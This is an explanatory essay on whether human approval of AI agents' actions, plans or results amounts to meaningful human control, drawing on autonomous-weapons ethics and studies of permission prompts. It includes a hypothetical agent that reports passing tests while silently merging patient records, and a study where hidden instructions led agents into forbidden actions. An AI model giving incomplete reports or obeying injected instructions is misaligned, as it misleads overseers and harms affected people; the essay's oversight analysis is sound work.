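# Does approving an AI agent's work count as control? A test from the debate on autonomous weapons

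## Meaningful human control, AI agents and the act of approval

Meaningful human control is human control over an autonomous system that is sufficient for a person to be morally responsible for what the system does. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, in which campaigners, governments and philosophers have argued since 2013 about what a person must know and do for a machine's attack to count as their own act. A similar question now arises in the civilian use of AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by planning and taking several steps, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Users often supervise an agent by approving its actions, its plans or its finished work, without being able to check whether what they approve is right. The debate on weapons has produced a demanding standard for judging whether such approval counts as control.

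### How the phrase arose

Autonomous weapons select targets and apply force to them without human intervention, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). A person still launches the weapon but probably does not know who or what it will strike, or when or where.

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in *Killer Robots* (April 2013), a critique of British policy. The government had told parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had described a drone that finds a target and reports it to a supervisor for authorisation, and had said it was "only a small technical step" from that to a drone that fires based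 on its own sensor data. The ministry thought that such an attack could be entirely legal. Article 36 objected that humans set some of the mission's parameters even for a fully autonomous weapon, so simply promising human control rules out almost nothing.

It therefore called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and listed what this would require. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why a given object came up as a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's effects. A human must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must also be accountable for its outcome.

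The words "individual attacks" matter because, as Article 36 (2016) later explained, the law of war requires human judgment attack by attack. It added that commanders with more autonomous weapons might come to treat ever larger operations as a single attack. A commander who judges a large operation only by its broad expected outcome may approve many actions within it that would each be unlawful. Other people took up the phrase "meaningful human control" without "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, noted in 2014 that this left open whether the control was over weapon systems, their critical functions, or individual attacks. By 2016 some campaigners were using the phrase to define the weapons themselves. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic,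 described fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control.

Article 36 used "meaningful" to mark a threshold that governments still have to define, as they would with "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient". Horowitz and Scharre (2015), however, warned in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a paper for the think tank Center for a New American Security, that without a clear definition "meaningful human control" could become an empty platitude that appears to settle the problem and leads to bad policy.

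### What people feared

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) distinguish three ethical objections to autonomous weapons: they may kill unlawfully, delegating life-and-death decisions to machines is wrong in itself, and their use creates a responsibility gap.

The objection that autonomous weapons would kill unlawfully is about what machines can do. The laws of war require an attacker to tell combatants from civilians, to keep expected civilian harm in proportion to the military advantage, and to use violence only where it is necessary. A weapon that cannot meet these requirements may lead armies to commit more wrongs and crimes. Better engineering might answer the objection, but Article 36 doubted this because it regards proportionality as a moral judgment that the law requires of humans, not a problem that software could solve.

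Other critics hold that letting a machine decide to kill is wrong however accurate the machine becomes, so test results cannot change their minds. When the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched, Thomas Nash, then director of Article 36, said that giving a machine the power to decide who lives or dies "crosses a fundamental moral line" (IBTimes UK, *Rage Against The Machines*).

A responsibility gap arises when a system causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. Horowitz and Scharre describe how this could happen with a weapon that meets every legal requirement while it works properly, but then malfunctions and strikes the wrong target. People designed, tested and deployed the weapon, but none of them chose that target. As a real example, they cite the US Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft early in the 2003 Iraq war and killed the pilots.

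### Why a human in the loop was not enough

An obvious remedy is to keep a human "in the loop". In military usage, this means that a weapon engages only targets a human operator has selected. A human "on the loop" instead monitors a weapon that selects its own targets, and the human can halt it. "In the loop" is also used more loosely for any system that needs a person to act before it proceeds. Critics found this looser idea too weak.

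Horowitz and Scharre, crediting the philosopher Peter Asaro, imagine a person in a room who must press a button that fires a weapon every time a light bulb goes on. A human fires every shot, but they call human control over the weapon "far from meaningful". The operator takes the positive action that Article 36 asked for but knows nothing about the target, the context or the consequences. One of Article 36's two basic premises makes the same point, that a person who simply presses "fire" when a computer indicates it, without clarity or awareness, does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

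People can rely on machines for information and act fast without losing control, despite what the light bulb example might suggest. A fighter pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range learns about the engagement entirely through sensors and computers, and may decide in seconds. Horowitz and Scharre still count this as meaningful control, because the pilot combines the sensor data with other knowledge of the weapon, the possible targets and the situation, and judges whether the attack is lawful and appropriate. They also describe how people can control weapons without approving each shot. At least thirty countries have defensive systems that fire at incoming missiles, rockets or planes too quickly for a human to do so. People control these systems by setting the rules of engagement, deciding when to switch the system on, and monitoring it so that they can switch it off.

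These cases led Horowitz and Scharre to three components of meaningful control: operators make informed and conscious decisions, they have enough information to ensure that what they do is lawful, and the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, make effective control possible. They rejected a stricter proposal under which a commander would need full awareness of the target area and the means to call off an attack at any moment. Soldiers have lacked such awareness since the catapult, and even a rock cannot be called back once it is thrown. Almost no past weapon could meet the stricter standard, so it would reveal little about what autonomy changes. The same caution applies to civilian standards, since managers signed off on work they could not check long before AI agents existed. But the person with the light bulb still lacks meaningful control, because that person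 does not have even the pilot's modest knowledge.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give further reasons why a human's mere presence is a weak form of control. A person may be able to influence one part of a process but not the parts that matter more morally. Even someone whose intentional actions make a real difference to the outcome may be unable to respond properly under the circumstances, or may misjudge what the system can do. Criminal responsibility also usually presupposes knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A government that simply names someone as responsible, without ensuring that these conditions are met, may create a rule that is unfair and hard for courts to enforce.

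### Where policy stands

The United States does not use "meaningful human control" as its standard. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. For US officials, what counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the setting. In their view, human judgment requires people to be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it manually.

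The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this wording has lacked a clear definition. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the standard into law and partly define it. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control through fail-safe mechanisms. They would also receive adequate monitoring data, and the system would record how it selected targets. The draft also largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons. Its drafters evidently consider wide autonomy compatible with human responsibility, provided that people can monitor and stop the system.

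International rules are less settled. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On 21 November 2026 the parties to that treaty gave a group of governmental experts two years to draw up an international instrument on these weapons, but postponed deciding whether it will be binding. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and Jurist reported that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Campaigners counted 98 states as supporting one or open to it. The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". Thirteen years after Article 36 coined the phrase, no treaty defines it, so anyone who wants to apply it has to look for a definition elsewhere.

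### Guidance control and the two conditions

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, set out to supply the definition that this debate has lacked. They turned to the philosophy of free will, where control has long been a central topic, and drew on the theory of "guidance control" that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. Fischer and Ravizza asked when people have enough control over their everyday actions to be morally responsible for them. They answered that the decision process behind an action must respond to reasons and must be the person's own.

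A process responds to reasons if, in a wide enough range of circumstances, it would lead the person to recognise a strong reason to act otherwise and to act on it. A severe phobia can prevent this. An agoraphobic person may see someone in the street who needs help and accept that they ought to go out, but be unable to. A process is a person's own if they have taken responsibility for it. To do so, they must see, on appropriate evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may react to them morally as a result. A brainwashed person's behaviour may respond very well to reasons, but the process is not their own because the reasons are somebody else's. By contrast, a person who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen to rely on a random method and has to accept that others will hold them accountable for the decision.

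Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then treat an autonomous system as part of the decision process through which people act, and apply both of Fischer and Ravizza's demands to the people and the machine together. The first resulting condition, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant facts and human reasons, so that it would change if they changed. The second, tracing, requires the system's actions to lead back to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and that others may hold them accountable for its actions.

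On the view of responsibility they adopt, delegating a decision to a machine does not by itself remove human responsibility, and a highly autonomous weapon could in principle remain under meaningful human control. The two conditions therefore don't support the view that delegating killing is wrong in itself. The account addresses the responsibility gap much more directly, because it specifies what someone must understand to be responsible.

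An arrangement that fails either condition is not under meaningful human control, but one that meets both may still lack something else that control requires. Control also does not make a system good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the case of a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and deliberately uses it in an unlawful attack. Both conditions hold because the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander understands it. The attack is a war crime, and the commander is culpable because it was under full human control.

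The two philosophers intended their account for more than weapons. They hold that human control matters wherever basic rights such as life, physical integrity, freedom and privacy are at stake, and they mention health care and the abuse of personal data. Their detailed civilian example was the self-driving car, so applying the conditions to an AI agent in an office extends the account to a kind of system they did not examine.

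### Agents and three kinds of approval

An AI agent takes actions itself, whereas a chatbot that only answers questions leaves every action to the person who reads the answer. Given a goal, an agent chooses a step, carries it out and uses the result to choose the next one, so a single instruction can start a long series of actions. The agent's work must wait for a person, the reviewer, to approve or reject it, and approval can come at three points.

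With a permission prompt, the reviewer approves or rejects a single action, such as deleting a folder or sending an email, before the agent takes it. This resembles the demand for control over individual attacks, because a human decides each case and can stop a harmful step in time. But the reviewer sees little beyond that step and may have to answer many requests a day.

With plan approval, the reviewer agrees to what the agent intends to do before it starts. The reviewer sees the whole job at once, usually in ordinary language, and can correct a misunderstanding of the goal before the agent acts on it. But they approve only a description, and the agent may carry it out badly or meet something the plan did not foresee. The larger the job that one approval covers, the more the reviewer resembles the commander who approves an operation and every strike inside it.

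Result review means accepting or rejecting finished work, such as a program, a report or a converted database, which often comes with the agent's own summary. A reviewer may learn more from examining the work than from any plan, but one who cannot examine it has to rely on the summary. Some of the agent's actions along the way may also have already had effects that rejecting the work does not reverse.

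One job can involve all three. They differ in when the human decides and what the human sees, so an organisation that says only that "a human approves the agent's work" leaves out most of what is needed to judge its control.

### An invented example: the clinic's records

In a hypothetical case, a clinic manager wants to move 4,000 patient records from an old booking system to a new one. The manager knows the clinic well but cannot read code, and gives the job to an AI agent. The agent writes and runs a script to convert the records, runs a set of tests, and reports that they all passed. It then asks for approval to go live, meaning that staff will start using the new system, and the manager approves.

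The script wrongly merges the records of any two patients who share a name and a birth date, so one patient's appointments now appear in another's record. None of the tests includes such a pair, so it is true that all the tests passed, as reported. The 4,000 records also look complete to anyone who opens a few of them, because most patients don't share both a name and a birth date with anyone else at the clinic.

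The request to go live looks like a permission prompt, since it concerns one action that the agent has not yet taken, but it is effectively a result review because the manager is accepting a finished conversion. Earlier requests might not have helped. A permission prompt before the conversion would have shown a command that the manager cannot read, and a plan might have included a line such as "combine duplicate patients", which sounds like routine data cleanup.

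Unlike the person with the light bulb, the manager knows what the records are for, what they want from the new system and who will suffer if it goes wrong, and they could have refused. But they have only the agent's report on the point that matters, which is whether each patient still has a record of their own. The old system stays available for thirty days after the switch, so if a receptionist or a patient notices a merged record in that time, the clinic can still recover the separate entries.

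## Deciding which system and whose reasons are under test

Before applying the two conditions to an approval, assessors have to decide what should be under control and whose reasons it should respond to. Both answers should be broader than the agent and the person who clicked "approve", but people easily skip this step because the narrower answers look obvious. Two assessors who agree on every fact about the clinic's records can still reach opposite verdicts if they answer these questions differently.

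### The whole arrangement

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use "system" broadly, to cover the machine, its human operators and the interfaces that help them decide. The surroundings matter too. On their account, a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if engineers give such cars their own lane, where they meet no cyclists. Kozlovski (2025) explains in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that an assessment of a self-driving car also covers the legal and political institutions around the traffic.

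For an approval, the system under test therefore consists of the agent, the interface through which it asks, the reviewer, and the organisation that assigned the reviewer. The same click can be part of a strong or a weak arrangement. Suppose the clinic had asked a records technician to compare the two databases, and the button to go live appeared only once the technician was satisfied. The manager still could not read the script and would click the same way, but the arrangement would now respond to merged records. Replacing the manager with a skilled programmer, however, would achieve little if the screen showed only "all tests passed" and the clinic wanted an answer within a minute.

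An assessor can also draw the boundary too widely. If it includes everyone who ever influenced the agent, nearly every arrangement will have somebody who cared about patients. It makes sense to count only the people and safeguards that would affect this job, which leaves out an IT department that nobody would have called.

The phrase "meaningful human control" does not settle the boundary either. Kozlovski notes that it remains vague and contested in legal debate, citing the philosopher Scott Robbins among others. This is because each word can be read in several ways. "Meaningful" usually describes the control, but it could also describe the human, so that only someone with the right training counts. It could also refer to the things that give life meaning, over which people may want to keep the last word. The "human" might be the designer, the operator, the government that regulates the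 system or the person whom its decisions affect. On a looser reading, control is "human" whenever a machine decides as a human would, even if no person takes part. The phrase also leaves open what is under "control", which could be the training data, the inputs, the outputs, or the decision to use AI for the task at all.

In the clinic, the manager controls whether to use an agent and whether to go live, but not how the developer trained the agent. The patients control none of these things. So the claim that "a human was in control of the conversion" may be true if it refers to the choice to hand over the job, but false if it refers to what happened to the records.

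### Whose reasons count

The only explicit restriction Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven place on whose reasons a system must track is that they be human. A system can meet this tracking condition without always following its operator, provided it responds sufficiently to the relevant reasons of other people, such as designers, programmers or legislators. According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, an engineer who developed some of the software or a policymaker who regulated its use may count as exercising control and as partly responsible, even without direct contact with the system while it runs.

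Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect a self-driving car to obey all the traffic rules that public authorities set, and sometimes unwritten conventions too, but possibly not one driver's peculiar interpretation of them. In Kozlovski's example, a passenger wants to be home in time for a football match and wouldn't mind if the car ignored a stop sign that other drivers often overlook, but the car should still stop.

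An accounting agent might ask an employee to approve each payment but apply the employer's spending limits whatever the employee answers. If those limits are the relevant reasons, the agent may pass the tracking test even though the employee's approval has no effect. The employer could then truthfully claim that the payments were under human control, but not that the employee controlled them. Conversely, an agent may follow every decision its user makes and still fail the test, because the relevant reasons were someone else's.

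It therefore helps for any claim of control to name who has it. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines control as belonging to a particular person in a particular context. On this definition, we would ask whether the agent is under this employee's control for this payment, rather than whether it is under control in general.

Choosing the relevant reasons is a moral decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people who accept the tracking condition may still disagree about whether a system meets it, because they disagree about which norms the system should follow. They also expect the required responsiveness to vary, so a service robot in health care should respond more readily to a user's distress than one in a shop. An organisation that assesses its own agents has an incentive to count only its own reasons as relevant, because doing so can make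 the test much easier to pass.

Even an honest assessor may miss a relevant reason. In *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, Kuilman (2025) doubts that designers can know every stakeholder, value and fact that a design should take into account. On this view, any list of relevant reasons is provisional. Kuilman proposes letting people contest a system throughout its life, so that reasons its designers missed can still change it.

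### Near and remote reasons

A person can have many reasons for the same action. The philosophers Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio proposed ordering them on a scale by how close they are to the action. Proximal reasons, such as the intention to steer right, are the closest and usually simple. Distal reasons, such as plans, values and the norms of a society, are more remote and usually more complex. In an example of theirs that Veluwenkamp quotes, a car's turn to the right might reflect the driver's intention to leave the highway, the wish to go home, a plan to get to bed early, and the general goal of doing well at work.

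A system can respond very well to reasons at one end of this scale and badly to those at the other. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) recall the example of a car that can drive on request or by itself. The car may slow down, merge and give way when it should, yet fail to respond to the driver's plan to arrive home safely rather than quickly. The driver could approve every manoeuvre and still not get the journey they wanted.

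Baum and colleagues argue that the problem is more serious for AI agents. They imagine an agent that handles a research group leader's correspondence. It declines one meeting because the slot is taken and another because the topic is minor. Each refusal makes sense on its own, but over a week most of them go to students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader is committed to mentoring and would reject this pattern on reflection, but can't see it in any single refusal.

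Permission prompts would probably not have helped, since she would have had good grounds to approve each refusal. At each prompt, she would have considered her proximal reasons for declining that meeting, and her commitment to students would hardly have come up. Approving a plan would have brought in her distal reasons, but only those the plan mentioned. A review at the end of the week could have exposed the pattern if someone had sorted the refusals by who had requested the meeting. Baum and colleagues conclude that she needs to state such commitments before the agent starts work.

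Kozlovski reports a rule that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offered for cars when reasons at different distances conflict. The car should set aside any proximal reason that conflicts with a more distal one, then act on the most proximal reason that remains. In their example, a driver called Lucy takes the wheel because she wants to drive herself. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes over again because her wish to steer now conflicts with a more distal reason tied to safety.

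If this is right, a well-controlled agent will sometimes refuse to do what its reviewer has just approved. In the clinic, an agent that noticed the merged records and declined to go live would respond better to the manager's reasons than one that went live because it had approval.

The rule is only one possible policy, though, and remoteness is a poor measure of importance. Suppose a receptionist sees the agent about to delete an entry and objects that it belongs to a different patient. That objection should clearly take priority over the plan to finish the conversion by Friday, even though the plan is more distal and the objection concerns a single action. The scale is more useful for reminding people which reasons an approval may have missed than for ranking them.

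### Good reasons and mere motives

So far "reasons" has covered two things, which Veluwenkamp separates. A motivating reason is the reason for which someone acts. On an influential view, it consists of a belief and a desire, such as the belief that it will rain and the desire to stay dry. A normative reason is a consideration that really counts in favour of an action, and most philosophers take such reasons to be facts. Someone who carries an umbrella because they wrongly believe it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. People can be wrong about the facts, as in this example, or about what the facts count in favour of. Both kinds of reason can be proximal or distal.

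Veluwenkamp argues that much of the literature is wrong to describe tracking in terms of intentions and plans, which are closer to motivating reasons than to normative ones. The tracking condition owes much of its appeal to theories of individual responsibility, which can explain why addicts and people under hypnosis lack control only by appealing to normative reasons. An addict who takes a drug acts on a motivating reason, which combines an irresistible desire for a high with the belief that the drug will provide it. If responding to motivating reasons were enough for control, the addict would be in control. Addicts lack control because they cannot respond to the good reasons to stop.

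The clinic manager is like the person with the umbrella. The manager believes that the conversion is correct and wants the new system running, and so has a motivating reason to approve. But the script has merged different patients' records, which is a strong normative reason against going live. An arrangement that reliably carries out the manager's approval responds to the manager's motives, but on Veluwenkamp's reading that does not show that it tracks the reasons that matter.

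This reading has drawbacks. It would seem to change the verdict on the commander who knowingly uses a weapon in an unlawful attack, since the moral reasons against the attack don't affect what the weapon does. If only good reasons count, "under control" starts to mean "behaves well", although the two are deliberately kept separate in the original account.

Kozlovski uses two requests to a self-driving car to raise a related difficulty. One passenger wants to run over a neighbour's flower bed in revenge. A car that tracked only normative reasons might refuse, which seems sensible. The other passenger, a gambling addict, wants to go to a casino to gamble away their child's college fund. There are excellent reasons against this trip, but it is much less clear that the car should refuse. People seem entitled, in some matters, to have a system act on their bad reasons.

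### Reasons that belong to nobody in particular

Veluwenkamp sees a further problem in the move to normative reasons. Some reasons are agent-relative: they depend on who the person is. If someone should visit a woman because she is their mother, that reason does not apply in the same way to a stranger. Other reasons are agent-neutral and apply to anyone in the same position. Classical utilitarianism holds that everyone has the same moral reason to do whatever produces the most happiness, so on that view the family tie is not itself a reason to visit.

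Several advocates of the account want tracking to help show who is responsible. They reason that if a system responds to the driver's reasons, the driver is in control. But if all reasons are agent-neutral, the operator and the designer have the same ones, so tracking those reasons cannot single out either of them. At the clinic, the possibility that a merged record could harm a patient gives the manager a reason to prevent the mistake, but it gives the same reason to the agent's developer and to any receptionist who notices.

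Veluwenkamp describes three possible responses. Advocates of the account could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but this would rule out many moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but would then need a new justification for the tracking condition. Or they could use tracing instead of tracking to assign responsibility, which is the option Veluwenkamp finds most plausible.

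Baum and colleagues reply that reasons become a person's own through the roles she holds. The head of the research group has obligations she did not invent because she supervises students, belongs to an institution with confidentiality rules, and has a contract with a funder. Confidentiality may ultimately rest on considerations that apply to everyone, but it binds her as a member of this institution, so an agent that responds to it is responding to one of her reasons. On this account, an employer's reasons can also become an employee's. They caution, however, that the instructions she gives her agent may then partly repeat constraints she did not write.

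The reply works fairly well for the clinic manager, whose job includes a duty to look after patients' records. It explains why the manager cannot dismiss the patients' interests as somebody else's business, though the manager is not the only person with such a duty, since the developer also has a role.

### A private user

Baum and colleagues accept that their reply limits the account to cases where someone's role supplies the reasons. That seems to exclude many people who use agents at home, because someone who asks an agent to sort family photographs or book a holiday is not acting as a manager or supervisor.

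Private life has roles too, which narrows the gap. An agent that posts the family photographs publicly may ignore a reason its user has as a parent. But a role can also give users a reason against what they ask for. Kozlovski's gambler is also a parent, and as a parent has a strong reason not to go to the casino. A car that tracked the gambler's role-based reasons would drive the gambler home. So where the reply covers private users, it can justify overruling them, even on a matter they may think is theirs to decide.

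Other private choices involve no role that could settle them. Kozlovski discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Perhaps neither is better, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal and toss a coin. Ruth Chang, another philosopher, argues that in such cases people can create a new reason for one option by committing to it. If she is right, an agent that picked a career for its user would leave out the user's own commitment, which matters even if the career is a good one.

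This suggests a fix that the role-based reply lacks. When a matter is a person's own to decide, their decision can itself count as one of the relevant reasons. The user's wish to go to the sea then matters because it is the user's holiday, even if the mountains would have been better value. This fix does not cover choices the user makes for other people.

Somebody still has to decide which matters are the user's own. Kozlovski describes a proposal to set explicit moral boundaries for automated cars. These might forbid a car to drive onto lawns except in an emergency, and also forbid it to judge a passenger's choice of destination. Such a car would take a gambler to the casino even if a child's college fund were at stake, and the child might reasonably object to that boundary.

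### The reasons at stake in the clinic

For the clinic, the system under test consists of the agent with its script and tests, the screen that shows the report, the manager, and the clinic's procedures, including keeping the old system available for thirty days. The relevant reasons come from several groups.

| Whose reasons | Close to the decision to go live | More remote |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Do not switch while my record contains someone else's appointments | Receive the right care; keep personal information private |
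| Manager | Switch now if the conversion is correct | Have a booking system that works; look after the records properly |
| Receptionists and clinicians | Have the right record open when a patient arrives | Treat patients safely; avoid repeating work |
| The clinic as employer | Avoid an interruption to appointments | Meet its duties to patients; keep costs reasonable |
| Lawmakers | Prevent disclosure of one patient's details to another | Protect health information in general |
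| The agent's developer | Stop the agent from acting on a conversion it has not checked properly | Supply a product that is safe for this kind of work |

Some motives do not belong in the table because they are not reasons for going live with merged records, even though they could influence what happens. For example, the manager may want to finish before a holiday, and the developer may want to advertise a high rate of completed jobs.

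Most of the reasons that do belong there support one requirement, that each patient should have a complete record of their own. This is demanding because the agent has to combine two entries in the old system when they belong to one person, but keep them apart when they belong to two people who share a name and a birth date. The instruction "combine duplicate patients" states only the first part.

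The patients have the most to lose from a mistake, but nobody asks them to approve anything. Baum and colleagues hold that the people whose interests an arrangement should protect are entitled to demand an answer when it harms them, but that they need recognised standing and resources to do so. A patient can complain only after noticing that something is wrong. Until then, the patients' reasons can affect the conversion only through the manager, the staff, or whatever the agent and its tests check.

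## Testing whether outcomes change with the user's reasons

Once assessors know whose reasons are relevant, they must find out whether the system would have behaved differently if those reasons, or the facts behind them, had been different. A good outcome is not enough to show this. Suppose the clinic's conversion had kept every patient's record separate. The agent might have checked for patients who share a name and birth date, or the clinic might have had no such patients. The system would have responded to such patients only in the first case.

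### What tracking requires

The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the idea of tracking in his 1981 theory of knowledge to exclude beliefs that are well supported but true only by luck. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a television viewer who goes to make coffee when Federer is close to beating Nadal in a Wimbledon final. Rain then interrupts the match, and the broadcaster shows the previous year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. The viewer comes back, sees Federer serving at match point, switches off and concludes that Federer is this year's champion. Play later resumes and Federer does win. The viewer's belief is true and well supported, but the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

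Nozick therefore required a belief to vary with the facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this requirement to a soldier who uses some method, such as a sensor system, to find out whether there are children at a target. Two conditionals must hold:

- If there were no children at the target, the method would not indicate that there were.
- If there were children at the target, the method would indicate that there were.

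Both describe what would happen in circumstances that may never arise, so a single strike that harms no child cannot confirm them.

Tracking requires the system to keep people's beliefs in line with the facts and to behave in line with the relevant moral reasons. If the people at the target turned out to be young men carrying explosives, whom the law might allow the soldier to attack, the reasons would change and the system's behaviour should change with them. A system fails to track if it detects children perfectly but fires anyway, or if it obeys every order to spare children but cannot tell when any are there.

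A system can also get the right answers by responding to the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that was trained to tell wolves from huskies. It did well on new photographs, but it had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures but not the husky pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. More photographs of the usual kind would never have exposed the fault, because the tester needed a picture of a husky in snow or a wolf without it. The clinic's tests had the same weakness, since none included two patients with the same name and birth date.

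Systems that work with probabilities can qualify under this account, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave the required reliability to be set for each purpose. But they require a system to respond to the relevant reasons "demonstrably and verifiably", so anyone who claims that an approval arrangement amounts to control needs evidence that it responds to those reasons.

### Measuring responsiveness

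Approval is a yes-or-no decision, so it is possible to count how far it depends on the quality of the proposal. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer no formula, and the following measure is a new application of their condition, not part of their account:

**responsiveness = share of good proposals approved − share of bad proposals approved**

A reviewer who approves every good proposal and no bad one scores 100 points. One who approves everything scores zero, because a proposal's quality makes no difference to the decision. A reviewer who tosses a coin and approves half of the good proposals and half of the bad ones also scores zero. Medical statisticians use the same calculation, called Youden's index, to rate diagnostic tests. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, similarly describes the monitoring of AI systems as a "signal detection task".

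The measure depends on the moral choice discussed earlier, because somebody has to decide which proposals are good. It also gives every bad proposal the same weight. A reviewer who stops ten trivial mistakes but lets one disaster through can score higher than one who stops only the disaster, so serious dangers need a separate count.

The two conditionals concern the same case under different facts. The measure only approximates them because it compares different proposals, which may also differ in irrelevant ways. If all the bad requests in a test were unusually long, reviewers could score well by rejecting long requests, much as the classifier scored well by detecting snow. The best test takes an ordinary request and changes only what is needed to make it bad.

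### Does the approval add anything?

An arrangement as a whole can score highly even if the human approval contributed nothing, because the agent, its tests or a technical barrier may account for the entire score. Assessors should therefore ask whether the whole system tracks the relevant reasons, and separately whether the approval makes it track them better. A system with a reliable agent may track them just as well without the approval.

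*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents, built on small open models, on office tasks. Half of the runs included hidden instructions meant to steer the agent into doing something the user had forbidden. One version of the experiment approved every request automatically. In that version, one agent completed the legitimate task in 104 of 120 ordinary runs and carried out a forbidden action in 52 of 120 runs with hidden instructions. For the other agent, the figures were 110 and 58. The gap between the two rates was 43 percentage points for both agents, and it came entirely from the agents' own behaviour because approval was automatic.

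The contribution of a human approver is also measurable. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, modelled an autonomous weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final decision to an operator. They define the operator's share of causal responsibility as

**H(Z|Y) / H(Z)**

where Z is the outcome (engage or not), Y is the machine's classification, and H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. The top line is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's classification is known. If the operator always follows the machine, nothing remains and the share is zero. If the outcome has no connection with the classification, the share is one.

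In Douer and Meyer's calculations, the operator's share fell below 20% once the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, and came close to zero at three times. The share fell even though the operator had independent information, could overrule the machine and behaved rationally, because the operator did best by deferring. They conclude that demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

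Their formula measures how much difference the human makes, but not whether it is an improvement. An operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would get the maximum share. Their model excludes this case by assuming that the operator is rational. Someone assessing real approvals cannot assume this, so they need to know both how often the reviewer changes the outcome and whether the changes are for the better. Douer and Meyer also found that an operator whose priorities differed greatly from the designers' kept a share of 40 to 50%, even when the machine was three times as good. A reviewer who cares about something the agent's developer neglected may therefore still contribute a good deal.

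### One dangerous command among many

The most direct evidence on permission prompts comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired by Anthropic through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it never ran anything harmful.

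This is close to an ideal test of the second conditional, because a dangerous command appears in the middle of ordinary work and everything else stays the same. The testers rejected the command in 143 cases (13.6%). An automated check, which Anthropic was about to make the default in place of manual approval, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers' decisions would have added little to the check. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only 6 that it let through. If both had needed to approve a command before it ran, they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands instead of 937, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, and the testers had no projects or data of their own to lose. People may review commands more carefully when their own files are at risk, but they would have to be far more careful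 to raise the catch rate much.

The catch rate also fell as the sessions went on. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, in which people respond less to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. But Anthropic does not explain how it chose when to insert each dangerous command. If it went by time, testers who clicked through quickly would have been overrepresented among those who had seen 50 or more prompts, and some of the decline would reflect differences between testers rather than habituation. The low starting rate is at least as troubling, because testers failed to block most dangerous commands even early in a session, when habituation could explain little.

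Other evidence suggests that many users stop checking the agent's requests or let it act without asking. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described "approval fatigue" and reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. By August 2026 the company was reporting 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all prompts, and 62% of users had at some time used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files and counts user review as a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users choose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving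 it allows whatever code the file contains.

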